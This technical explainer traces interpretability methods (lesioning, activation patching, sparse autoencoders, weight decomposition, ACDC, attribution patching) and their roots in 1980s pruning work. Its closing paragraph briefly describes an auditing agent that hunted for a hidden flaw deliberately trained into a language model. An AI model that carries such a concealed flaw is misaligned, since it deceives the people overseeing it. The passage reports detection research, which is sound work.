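In Bau and colleagues' image generators, a unit has an activation at every position on a grid laid over the picture. The researchers linked units to objects in three steps:

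1. Generate many pictures and have a second network, trained to outline objects, mark the pixels that show trees, doors and so on.
2. Compare these outlines with the places where each unit is strongly active, and label the unit with the object that matches best.
3. Force a set of units to zero, then to a high value, and count how many tree pixels disappear or appear.

A layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ possible sets of 20 units, so the researchers could not try them all. Instead, they gave each unit an adjustable value between 0 and 1 and tuned all the values together by gradient descent.

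*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching off 20 tree units in a network that generates images of churches removed more than half of the tree pixels. The network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units could add a door where a building had a window, but not on a tree or in the sky.

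They also removed units from the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without retraining it:

| Units left in the layer | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

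The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Unlike skeletonization, this method also named the hidden units, although the names are rough. The unit labelled "airplane" was a decent airplane detector, but the area where it was active overlapped with actual airplanes by only 9%. The generator also sometimes produced windows while its window unit was inactive.

Attention heads are parts of the *transformer*, the design behind current language models. For each word, a head computes how much information to take from each of the other words available to it, then moves that information. Vig and colleagues tested heads with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. They replaced a head's attention pattern with the one it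 has when the last word is "he", and measured how the odds of the two continuations changed.

Intervening on ten of the 144 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the stereotypical candidate, one to the words just after it, and one to the other candidate. The sum of the individual heads' effects was close to the effect of changing all the heads together, so testing them one at a time was reasonably safe here.

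The heads with large effects were mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers intervened on neurons instead, using sentences like "The nurse said that", the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. So where gender bias seems to be located depends on whether researchers intervene on heads or neurons, although the two tests also used different sentences.

A layer's whole output is the coarsest of these mediators. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted a whole hidden state, and McGrath and colleagues replaced layer outputs and discovered that later layers compensate for the change. A network has so few layers that even a slow method can cover all of them. But Mueller and colleagues point out that each layer carries many features, so a large effect doesn't show how the network encodes the relevant one. They recommend layers mainly as a starting point for finer analysis.

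### Why a neuron can be the wrong part

Neurons are easy to list and test, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A popular explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space.

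Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The network can use three directions 120° apart:

- Feature 1 produces the activations (1, 0).
- Feature 2 produces (−0.5, 0.87).
- Feature 3 produces (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the products. If only feature 2 is present, the result is 1 for feature 2 and −0.5 for each of the others, so setting negative results to zero gives the correct value for all three. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if few features are present at a time.

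Now consider what different interventions do to the strength of each feature when it is present alone:

| Intervention | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Set neuron 2 to 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Remove the direction of feature 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Someone who lesioned neuron 1 might call it the neuron for feature 1, although it helps to code all three features. Setting neuron 2 to zero does more damage than the table shows, because features 2 and 3 then produce identical activations and the network can't distinguish them. Neither lesion removes feature 2 alone. To do that, the researcher has to subtract the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction, which changes both neurons.

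Researchers in the 1980s knew that units coded information jointly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that Paul Smolensky described distributed representations in 1986 as linear combinations of units. He also proposed viewing them along axes that do not line up with single units. In 1988, he and Mozer published relevance, a method that scores units one at a time. Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared whole patterns of activation in NETtalk, and Bullinaria computed directions in a similar network, but they only observed these patterns and directions, without intervening on them.

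Their goals probably explain some of this. Psychologists were simulating brain injuries such as strokes, which destroy cells. No injury removes a direction, so they had little reason to try it. Engineers who wanted smaller networks would also have gained little, since removing a direction doesn't reduce the number of units.

Superposition is also a harder problem than a distributed code. If a network has no more features than neurons, rotating the axes can in principle give every feature its own axis. NETtalk had 80 hidden units for 79 pairings of letters and sounds, so each pairing could have had its own axis. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular axes, so three features cannot each have one.

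### Learned subspaces

Geiger and colleagues' method, *distributed alignment search*, looks for better axes. They illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we think that h₁ stores p. We can test this by running the network on p = 0, q = 1 while copying in the value h₁ has when both are 1. If h₁ stores p, the answer should change to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the total of 1.54 is too low.

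The network stores p as the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, which always equals p. Copying in this combination's value changes both hidden units, to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is then 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

In a real network, researchers don't know the right combination in advance, so they write down an algorithm that the network might be following. Gradient descent then rotates the axes until copying values along them changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that receives two pairs of items and answers "true" when both pairs match or neither does. They found one subspace for each pair's comparison, and every intervention had the predicted effect.

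There are infinitely many subspaces, so the method can't search them all and needs a hypothesis to guide it. In the original version, researchers also had to search manually for the number of dimensions each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that learns this number too and applies it to Alpaca, a much larger language model. Activity that the hypothesis leaves out goes into a remainder, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) says should be irrelevant to behaviour.

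### Sparse features

Researchers without a hypothesis can train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small extra network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry has its own direction. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and nonzero entries, in the hope that the entries that remain nonzero will be the features the original network uses. A *transcoder* is similar but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it approximates what the layer computes.

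Researchers intervene only after training an autoencoder, when they remove or strengthen a feature and measure the effect. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Samuel Marks and others, in which ablating sparse features was significantly more effective than ablating neurons.

An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They set the autoencoders to the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were common and others rare, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

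The fourth, called TopK, keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. It recovered 43% of the features, but 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the approach can work under favourable conditions.

With a real language model nobody has a list of true features to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders in which they held part of the network at or near random values, and compared these with normal ones:

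| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This result counts against the measures, though perhaps less than it appears to. One of the three kinds of partly random autoencoder could still learn a good deal, because training could turn each of its directions by up to 37°. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

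In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) also found problems with the usual measures. He audited six scores from a standard test suite and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, these two scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. When he compared four similar designs, a different design came first on many of the scores for each of three random starts. The most reliable score used 113 datasets where the older version used five, but even it did not reliably separate similar designs.

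These results weaken claims about what sparse features represent more than claims about their effects. If removing a direction changes the output, the direction has an effect even if its label is wrong. But the change doesn't show that the network uses that direction as a single feature.

Sparse features also take more work than neurons. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor for each autoencoder. Covering all 26 layers of their main model, Gemma-2-2B, would take 13 days on one processor, and each layer would then have 73,728 features to label.

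### Components of the weights

Features in the activations show what a network represents, but the weights do the computing. Le Cun and colleagues deleted individual weights in 1990, and since 2025 researchers have been trying to split weight matrices into components that are more meaningful than individual weights.

The usual building block is a *rank-one* matrix, which responds to one direction in its input and produces output along one direction. Such a component can involve every weight in a 768 × 768 matrix, which has about 590,000 weights, but takes only 1,536 numbers to describe.

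A standard technique, singular value decomposition, already splits any matrix into rank-one components. But *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that it can't identify mechanisms in superposition, because it never produces more components than the matrix has dimensions and makes them all perpendicular. It also handles one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers.

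In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues trained components for a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. The components have to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should be necessary for any input. It must also be possible to remove the unnecessary ones in any combination, including combinations that an optimizer picks to do the most damage. Components that cancel each other out, like the groups of units that Sharma and colleagues found in 2017, must therefore count as necessary.

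The model ended up using about 10,000 of the 38,912 available components, and about 205 at each position in a text. Some of these components suggest that attention heads are not always the right mediator. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous word, and researchers would normally call it a "previous-token head". But one pair of components produced this behaviour in several heads at once, so ablating single heads would have split one mechanism into several. Removing the pair's query component greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other query components had little effect.

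The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that mattered for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. The output stayed reasonably close to the original model's for about 20 steps of the optimizer, but by 160 steps it bore little relation to it.

It is also unclear how well the method scales. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix from each of three larger models. For each component, they showed a language model four passages that activated the component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components from Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the language model chose correctly 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, Cao and colleagues were testing a rival's method, and they applied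 it to a single matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the matrices they studied together.

Cao and colleagues' own method scored 57% on the same test. They argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they tie each component to a sparse feature in the activations that it reads or writes. A transcoder is a special case of this method, and it scored 60%. But the method may inherit the weaknesses of sparse features, because it finds those features with BatchTopK, one of the three designs that did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

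GPT-2 small gives an idea of how many candidates each approach has to deal with. The figure for sparse features assumes the common choice of 32 per dimension, and the one for weight components comes from Cao and colleagues:

| Mediator | Number in GPT-2 small | What finding them requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs | 12 | Nothing extra | Each carries many features |
| Attention heads | 144 | Nothing extra | Most have several roles |
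| Neurons in layer outputs | 9,216 | Nothing extra | Many respond to unrelated things |
| Learned subspaces | Infinite | A hypothesis and a training run | Can miss what nobody proposed |
| Sparse features | About 295,000 | An autoencoder for each layer | May not be the network's own |
| Weight components | 442,368 | Training on all the matrices | Many possible decompositions |

### Who chooses the variables?

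To claim that a subspace represents "entailment", a researcher first has to define a variable called entailment. Critics object that the choice of variables is therefore subjective, and that the mathematics of causation can't help because it applies only after someone has chosen them. Unsupervised methods don't avoid this, because someone still decides how many features an autoencoder may have, how sparse they should be and which text to train on, and then judges whether the results make sense.

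A natural assumption about what a network represents can be wrong. Researchers expected a network trained on the board game Othello to represent squares as black or white. Mueller and colleagues report that later work found it represents them as belonging to either the player whose turn it is or the opponent, so the code flips with every move.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) state the objection mathematically in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search uses rotations to match a network to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any function is allowed in place of a rotation, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also got perfect matches for language models with random weights, on a task those models could not do. Bullinaria had run into a similar problem when he found a direction that perfectly separated words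 he had grouped at random.

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which may not always be true. For example, language models seem to place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

People choose the variables, as the critics say, but that choice doesn't determine how a test will turn out. In the "p and q" network, the guess that h₁ stores p was reasonable but failed. Geiger and colleagues also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence implies another, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. They proposed a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and found a subspace that passed every test. They then found that they could split this subspace into two parts, each storing the identity of one word, so it did not encode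 the relation itself. They could not split the subspaces in the equality network this way, which suggests that the network does store whether two items match.

Researchers can also repeat a search on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network just as well, the match is little evidence of what training produced. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map needed is also a kind of evidence.

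## How do current interventions and searches differ from the early ones?

After choosing which parts of a network to intervene on, researchers must decide what to replace them with, what to measure at the output, and how to search. Early researchers mostly deleted parts or added noise, measured performance on a whole task, and either tried parts one at a time or estimated their effects with a derivative. Current researchers choose replacement values and output measures quite differently, but one of their most widely used search methods is nearly the same calculation that Mozer and Smolensky published in 1988.

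### What to put in a part's place

When researchers set a unit to zero to remove it, the rest of the network still receives the zero and processes it like any other value. Zero was the midpoint of the range in Mozer and Smolensky's simulations, where activations ran from −1 to 1, but it is the minimum in a network whose units run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 on every input. The unit carries no information about the input, but later units have adjusted to receiving 0.9, so setting it to zero could badly hurt the network's performance. Mozer and Smolensky realised that a constant could replace such a unit, yet their relevance measure could still give it a high score. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs leaves it at 0.9, so the measured effect is zero.

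Averages can also be unrealistic. If two units always have activations of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), replacing both with their averages may produce (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs when the network runs normally. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an argument that both zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it could have. They prefer activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with its value on a different input. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since patching only one of the two units can give (0, 0) or (1, 1). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give interchange intervention and causal tracing as other names for the method.

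The main advantage of patching is that the experimenter can choose the second input to isolate one difference. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The second prompt changes only who gives the bag, from John to Mary, so the right answer is "John". Both prompts require the model to determine that a name comes next and that it should be one of the two in the sentence.

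A simplified version has two invented components. Component N adds 4 points to each name's score because a name should come next. Component W adds 2 points to whichever name appears only once. On the first prompt, "Mary" therefore scores 6 and "John" scores 4.

| Intervention on the first prompt | Fall in Mary's score | Fall in Mary's lead over John |
|---|---|---|
| Delete N | 4 | 0 |
| Delete W | 2 | 2 |
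| Patch N from the second prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Patch W from the second prompt | 2 | 4 |

Deleting N changes Mary's score twice as much as deleting W, so N looks twice as important. Patching gives N an effect of zero because N does the same thing on both prompts, which leaves only W, the component that chooses between the names. This is the result we want when studying how the model makes that choice. Nanda points out that we can't learn from this experiment how the model predicts that a name should come next, which would require a different pair of prompts.

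In the real model, Nanda patched the running total of the layers' outputs at each word and layer. In early layers, the information that distinguished the prompts was at the second mention of a name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last word, where the model makes its prediction. Deleting those layers might have shown that they mattered, but not what information passed through them. Patching traced where the information went, but it didn't show what the model computed from it.

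The direction of copying also matters. Copying from the second prompt into the first damages a correct answer, much as a lesion does, while copying in the other direction tests whether one part is enough to restore the correct answer. If the model needs both of two parts, damaging either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. Restoring one does work when either part is enough, so restoration can find redundant parts that single lesions miss. Early researchers mostly damaged working networks, although the Shapley value calculations of 2004 also restored parts to a fully lesioned one.

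Researchers still add noise to networks, but often in a different place. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added it to NETtalk's weights, whereas some researchers now add it to the representation of a few input words, then copy activations from the undisturbed run back in, one at a time. This method doesn't require a matched prompt, but it gives researchers less control over what the comparison isolates.

No replacement value for activations is always best. Conmy and colleagues tested their search method on two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run known algorithms. The method recovered the circuits perfectly when they replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when they used activations from other inputs. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, say that researchers use many variants of patching and have little consensus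 on which to choose.

### What to measure

Mozer and Smolensky measured a unit's effect on the error over the whole training set. This suited networks that did one small task. A language model's training set covers almost everything people write about, so removing a component that only helps to choose between two names would barely change the average error. Conmy and colleagues say that explaining a language model's behaviour on all its inputs is currently intractable, which is why researchers study one behaviour at a time.

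For example, Michael Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". Any two-digit number above 17 is a sensible continuation, so they measured the total probability of those numbers minus the total probability of the rest. They took the replacement values from sentences in which the first year ends in 01, which rules out almost no endings for the second year. The measure and the replacement sentences together define what counts as part of the mechanism.

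A narrow measure can also be misleading. Nanda advises against using the probability of a single answer, because probabilities depend exponentially on the scores that the model computes. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.01% on one prompt and 50% on the other. A patch that takes the model halfway on a logarithmic scale raises the probability to only 0.7%, so it seems to have almost no effect. Nanda prefers the difference between the scores of two answers, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". This difference can still include irrelevant effects. GPT-2 small generally prefers "John", a more common word, and this preference accounts for about one point of a typical difference of three. Averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles cancels it out.

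Averages over chosen prompts can still hide effects that occur on only a few of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found a few components that responded only to a particular name. These had a real effect on one prompt but a small average effect over many. Whether they count as important depends on whether the researcher wants to explain a general skill or one answer.

An intervention's effect can also be measured on a hidden feature instead of the network's final answer. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) measured the activation of a single hidden feature in image classifiers. They estimated how much removing each of the small filters that connect one layer to the next would change that activation, then kept only the filters with the largest estimated effects. For one feature in the image classifier AlexNet, 13 of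 the 12,864 filters leading to it were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the original ones. The reduced circuit mostly detected a magenta dot, although a picture of the input that most strongly activates the feature had suggested something complicated.

Hamblin and colleagues also studied a unit that responded both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. When they scored filters on the terrier images alone, they found a circuit that preserved the response to terriers much better than the response to cylinders. Scoring on the cylinder images gave the reverse. The two circuits shared most of their early processing and then diverged. As a check, they split the images into two random mixtures of terriers and cylinders, and scoring on each mixture gave almost the same circuit. An average over the whole training set would have combined the two mechanisms into one score.

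### Testing every part and every connection

The simplest search is to patch every part in turn, which Mozer and Smolensky already considered too slow for much smaller networks. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on one prompt of 1,024 word pieces. Testing each combination would take a separate forward pass, and researchers usually want results for more than one prompt.

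Exhaustive patching also treats parts separately, whereas researchers want to know how they form a circuit. To find one by hand, they start at the output, test which components affect it directly, then test what affects those. Conmy and colleagues automated this search in 2023 with ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It represents the model as a graph, whose nodes might be attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them, and works as follows:

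1. Run the model on the prompts that show the behaviour and on a matched set that does not. Save the activations from the second set.
2. Start with all the edges in the circuit, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At the first node, take one incoming edge and replace the signal it carries with the saved one. Leave every other part of the current circuit as it is.
4. Measure how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
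5. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
6. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for the next node, until none are left.

Step 5 makes each test depend on the removals before it. In the earlier example, the task needs part C and at least one of parts A and B. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A and keeps B and C, because B is now necessary. If it tests B first, it keeps A and C. Either circuit works, but neither shows that A and B can substitute for each other. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order of testing affected their results.

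On the task about the war's dates, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and the result included all five types of component in their circuit. This is impressive, but it came from one choice of threshold and measure. To compare methods over all thresholds, Conmy and colleagues computed how well each one separated edges in circuits found by hand from other edges. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what guessing would achieve:

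| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own measure | Derivative score with the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a description of computer code | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Choosing between two names | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

ACDC was little or no better than guessing on two of the three tasks when it used the task's own measure. It searches for a circuit that does well on the measure, so it also tends to discard components that lower the score of the right answer. Some attention heads in the names circuit lower that score, and ACDC recovered them only with the KL divergence and very low thresholds.

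These scores also rely on the circuits found by hand being correct. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that those circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

### Estimating every effect at once

The last column of the table comes from a method that doesn't patch anything. It uses a derivative to estimate what patching would do, which is the idea behind attribution patching. The estimated change in the output measure is

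change ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the part's activation on the first prompt, a′ is its activation on the second, and ∂m/∂a is the slope of the measure m with respect to that activation on the first prompt. If the part has many numbers, like the output of an attention head, the program multiplies each change by its own slope and adds up the results.

Attribution patching gets all the activations from two forward passes and all the slopes from one backward pass. Nanda calculates the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-word prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

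In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to edges. Each input to an attention head is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so all the edges into that input have the same slope, and computing it once is enough to score them all. Their program ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the highest ones. On two of three tasks, it recovered the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. On the third, ACDC did better when it used the KL divergence.

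This happened even though the estimates were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actually patching each edge in a small model that completes descriptions of computer code. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice as large as the true effects. As in pruning, an inaccurate estimate can still be useful if it ranks the right parts near the top. Running ACDC on the edges that survived the quick method worked better than the quick method alone.

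Something similar had happened in pruning. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from a translation model and from a BERT model they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. When they ranked heads with a derivative, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss. Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone was slower and gave worse results, perhaps because most of the effects were too small to rank reliably. In one part of the translation model, only eight of 96 heads significantly changed the score when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it.

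### The match with 1988

To compare attribution patching with skeletonization, set the replacement value a′ to zero. The estimated change in the measure is then

−a × ∂m/∂a

Mozer and Smolensky's estimate of relevance was −∂E/∂α, where E is the error and α is the coefficient that multiplies the unit's activation. By the chain rule, this equals

−a × ∂E/∂a

The two formulas are identical if the output measure is the error.

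In 1988, the coefficient α scaled a unit's output between its normal activation and zero. Conmy and colleagues generalized the derivative score that Michel and colleagues had used for pruning, so that α instead moves between the activation on one prompt and the activation on another. They note that this gives attribution patching, apart from an absolute value. The new element is the use of a second prompt's activation in place of zero, which makes it possible to isolate a difference such as "John" and "Mary".

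Using absolute values is also a real difference. Mozer and Smolensky kept the sign, so opposite effects could cancel. Michel and colleagues, Syed and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each input's score before averaging, a step that Michel and colleagues say was crucial.

Researchers have run into the same problem with the output measure twice. Mozer and Smolensky replaced the squared error with a linear one because the slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as the network approaches the right answers. Syed and colleagues warn against using the KL divergence with attribution patching for essentially the same reason, and used the difference between two scores or probabilities instead. An unpatched model's divergence from itself is exactly zero, the lowest possible value, so every slope at that point is zero and every component appears unimportant.

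### Correcting for saturation

A derivative can badly underestimate an effect when a unit is saturated, and this also happens in transformers. An attention head compares a *query* from the current word with a *key* from each available word, then converts the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If one word already has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score hardly change the weights.

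Suppose the first of two words scores 5 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.993. On the second prompt the difference is −5 and the weight is 0.007, so patching would reduce the weight by 0.987. The slope at the starting point is 0.0066, and multiplying it by the change of −10 gives a predicted reduction of 0.066, about 15 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues correct for this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the slope only for what happens afterwards. In the example, the estimate would start from the true reduction of 0.987. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all the queries and keys together. On one pair of prompts about cities and countries, it identified many important components that the original method had ranked far too low.

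Another correction averages the slope over several points between the two activations. It is based on *integrated gradients*, a method for explaining which inputs influenced a prediction. In the earlier example of a saturated output unit with a weight of 8, removing the hidden unit changed the output by 0.500, but the derivative predicted a change of only 0.003. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points (with the hidden unit at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) also gives 0.500 to three decimal places, because the lower points lie on the steep part of the curve. This method needs a backward pass for each point. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), an overview of the field, credits Hanna and others with applying it to edges to get more faithful circuits.

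Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can also fail when a component has two large effects that nearly cancel. Suppose the component directly raises the measure by 5 and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a total of 0.5. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. They fix this by blocking the slope through each layer in turn and averaging the sizes of the results, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. With the later layer blocked in this example, the estimate rises to 5, so the component no longer looks negligible.

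The most reliable way to correct errors in the estimates is to measure the effects directly. Kramár and colleagues use the quick scores only to decide which components to patch first, then measure the effects of the top ones, which removes false alarms. To look for important components that the scores missed, they patch random groups of the rest and put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be. Mueller and colleagues' objection that attribution patching alone doesn't establish a causal effect is correct, but it applies only to effects that researchers haven't checked in this way. Mozer and Smolensky made a similar check in 1988 when they compared estimated with exact relevance, though on a network with only four inputs.

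### Do later researchers cite the earlier work?

The resemblance to skeletonization might suggest that researchers forgot the method and then reinvented it. Their citations give a more complicated picture:

| Work | Earlier pruning research it credits |
|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues (2019) | Le Cun and colleagues, Hassibi and Stork, and a 2016 paper on pruning image networks |
| Hamblin and colleagues (2022) | Mozer and Smolensky, and several recent papers |
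| Conmy and colleagues (2023) | Le Cun and colleagues, Hassibi and Stork, and Michel and colleagues |
| Syed and colleagues (2023) | Michel and colleagues, and a 2020 review of pruning |
| Kramár and colleagues (2024) | Three papers from 2016 to 2019 |

The last three papers document a path from pruning to current circuit discovery, but it doesn't reach back to 1988, and none of them lists Mozer and Smolensky in its references. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), in the first row, derives its score from a first-order approximation to the change in error when a part is removed. Michel and colleagues say that their own score is equivalent to it, and Conmy and colleagues relate that score to attribution patching.

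Hamblin and colleagues tested three pruning scores and cite Mozer and Smolensky as a source for one of them. Another comes from a 2020 paper whose title, *Progressive Skeletonization: Trimming more fat from a network at initialization*, clearly refers to Mozer and Smolensky's. At least some people who worked on pruning therefore knew the earlier paper well, and Hamblin and colleagues used that knowledge for interpretability a year before ACDC.

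A missing citation doesn't show that a researcher was unaware of a paper. Nanda's discussion of related work names no pruning research, and he says he hadn't come across earlier work that used gradients specifically to approximate patching. He could still have known about skeletonization, which approximates deletion. Can Rager, who worked on the edge method with Syed and Conmy, also co-wrote the survey by Mueller and colleagues, which cites Mozer and Smolensky, though not in connection with attribution patching.

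### How much of the work is automatic now?

ACDC and attribution patching automate measurement (or estimation) and selection. Conmy and colleagues state that a person still chooses the behaviour, prompts, output measure and kind of component before the search begins. The person also sets the threshold and, after the program returns a circuit, works out what each component does. *Unboxing the Black Box* says that attribution patching reduces the need for human supervision, but this applies only to the search.

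The search has become routine. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses attribution patching with integrated gradients, at the same settings, for all its circuit experiments. The original form of the score is also still used in pruning, where *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) ranks attention heads with it. That paper combines the score with a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, because the score misses part of what a head does, and two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar scores.

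MIB, a benchmark published in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks and five models. It mostly scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour, so it relies less on circuits found by hand. Methods based on attribution patching and methods that learn which components to keep did best. The benchmark tests how well a method selects components, so a circuit can score well even if no one knows what its parts compute.

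*Attribution graphs*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in March 2025, get closer to an explanation because they use sparse features instead of attention heads or neurons. For a single prompt, a program replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, holds the attention patterns fixed, and adds a correction for the transcoders' errors. In this substitute model, a feature's activation times the slope is exactly its direct contribution to another feature's input. This is the product from 1988 again, but the researchers built the substitute model so that the straight-line approximation is exact. The substitute may not work the way the original does, so they check important findings by intervening on the original model.

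Attribution graphs automate selection but only part of explanation. A program builds the graph and removes the least influential parts, and people usually then group the remaining features and describe what each group does. The Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Language models can also write the descriptions. Conmy and colleagues noted in 2023 that one group had used language models to label neurons, and that little other work had tried to automate interpretability. But a label isn't much use if the component has no clear meaning, and Cao and colleagues' odd-one-out test suggests that many components don't have one.

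AI agents also test their own explanations. MAIA, a system from 2024, proposes what a unit in an image network responds to, generates or edits images to test the idea, and revises its description. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that could question a language model and inspect its sparse features to find a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. These agents automate some of the explanation, but people chose the question. In Anthropic's test, people could tell that most of the individual investigations had failed because they already knew what the flaw was.
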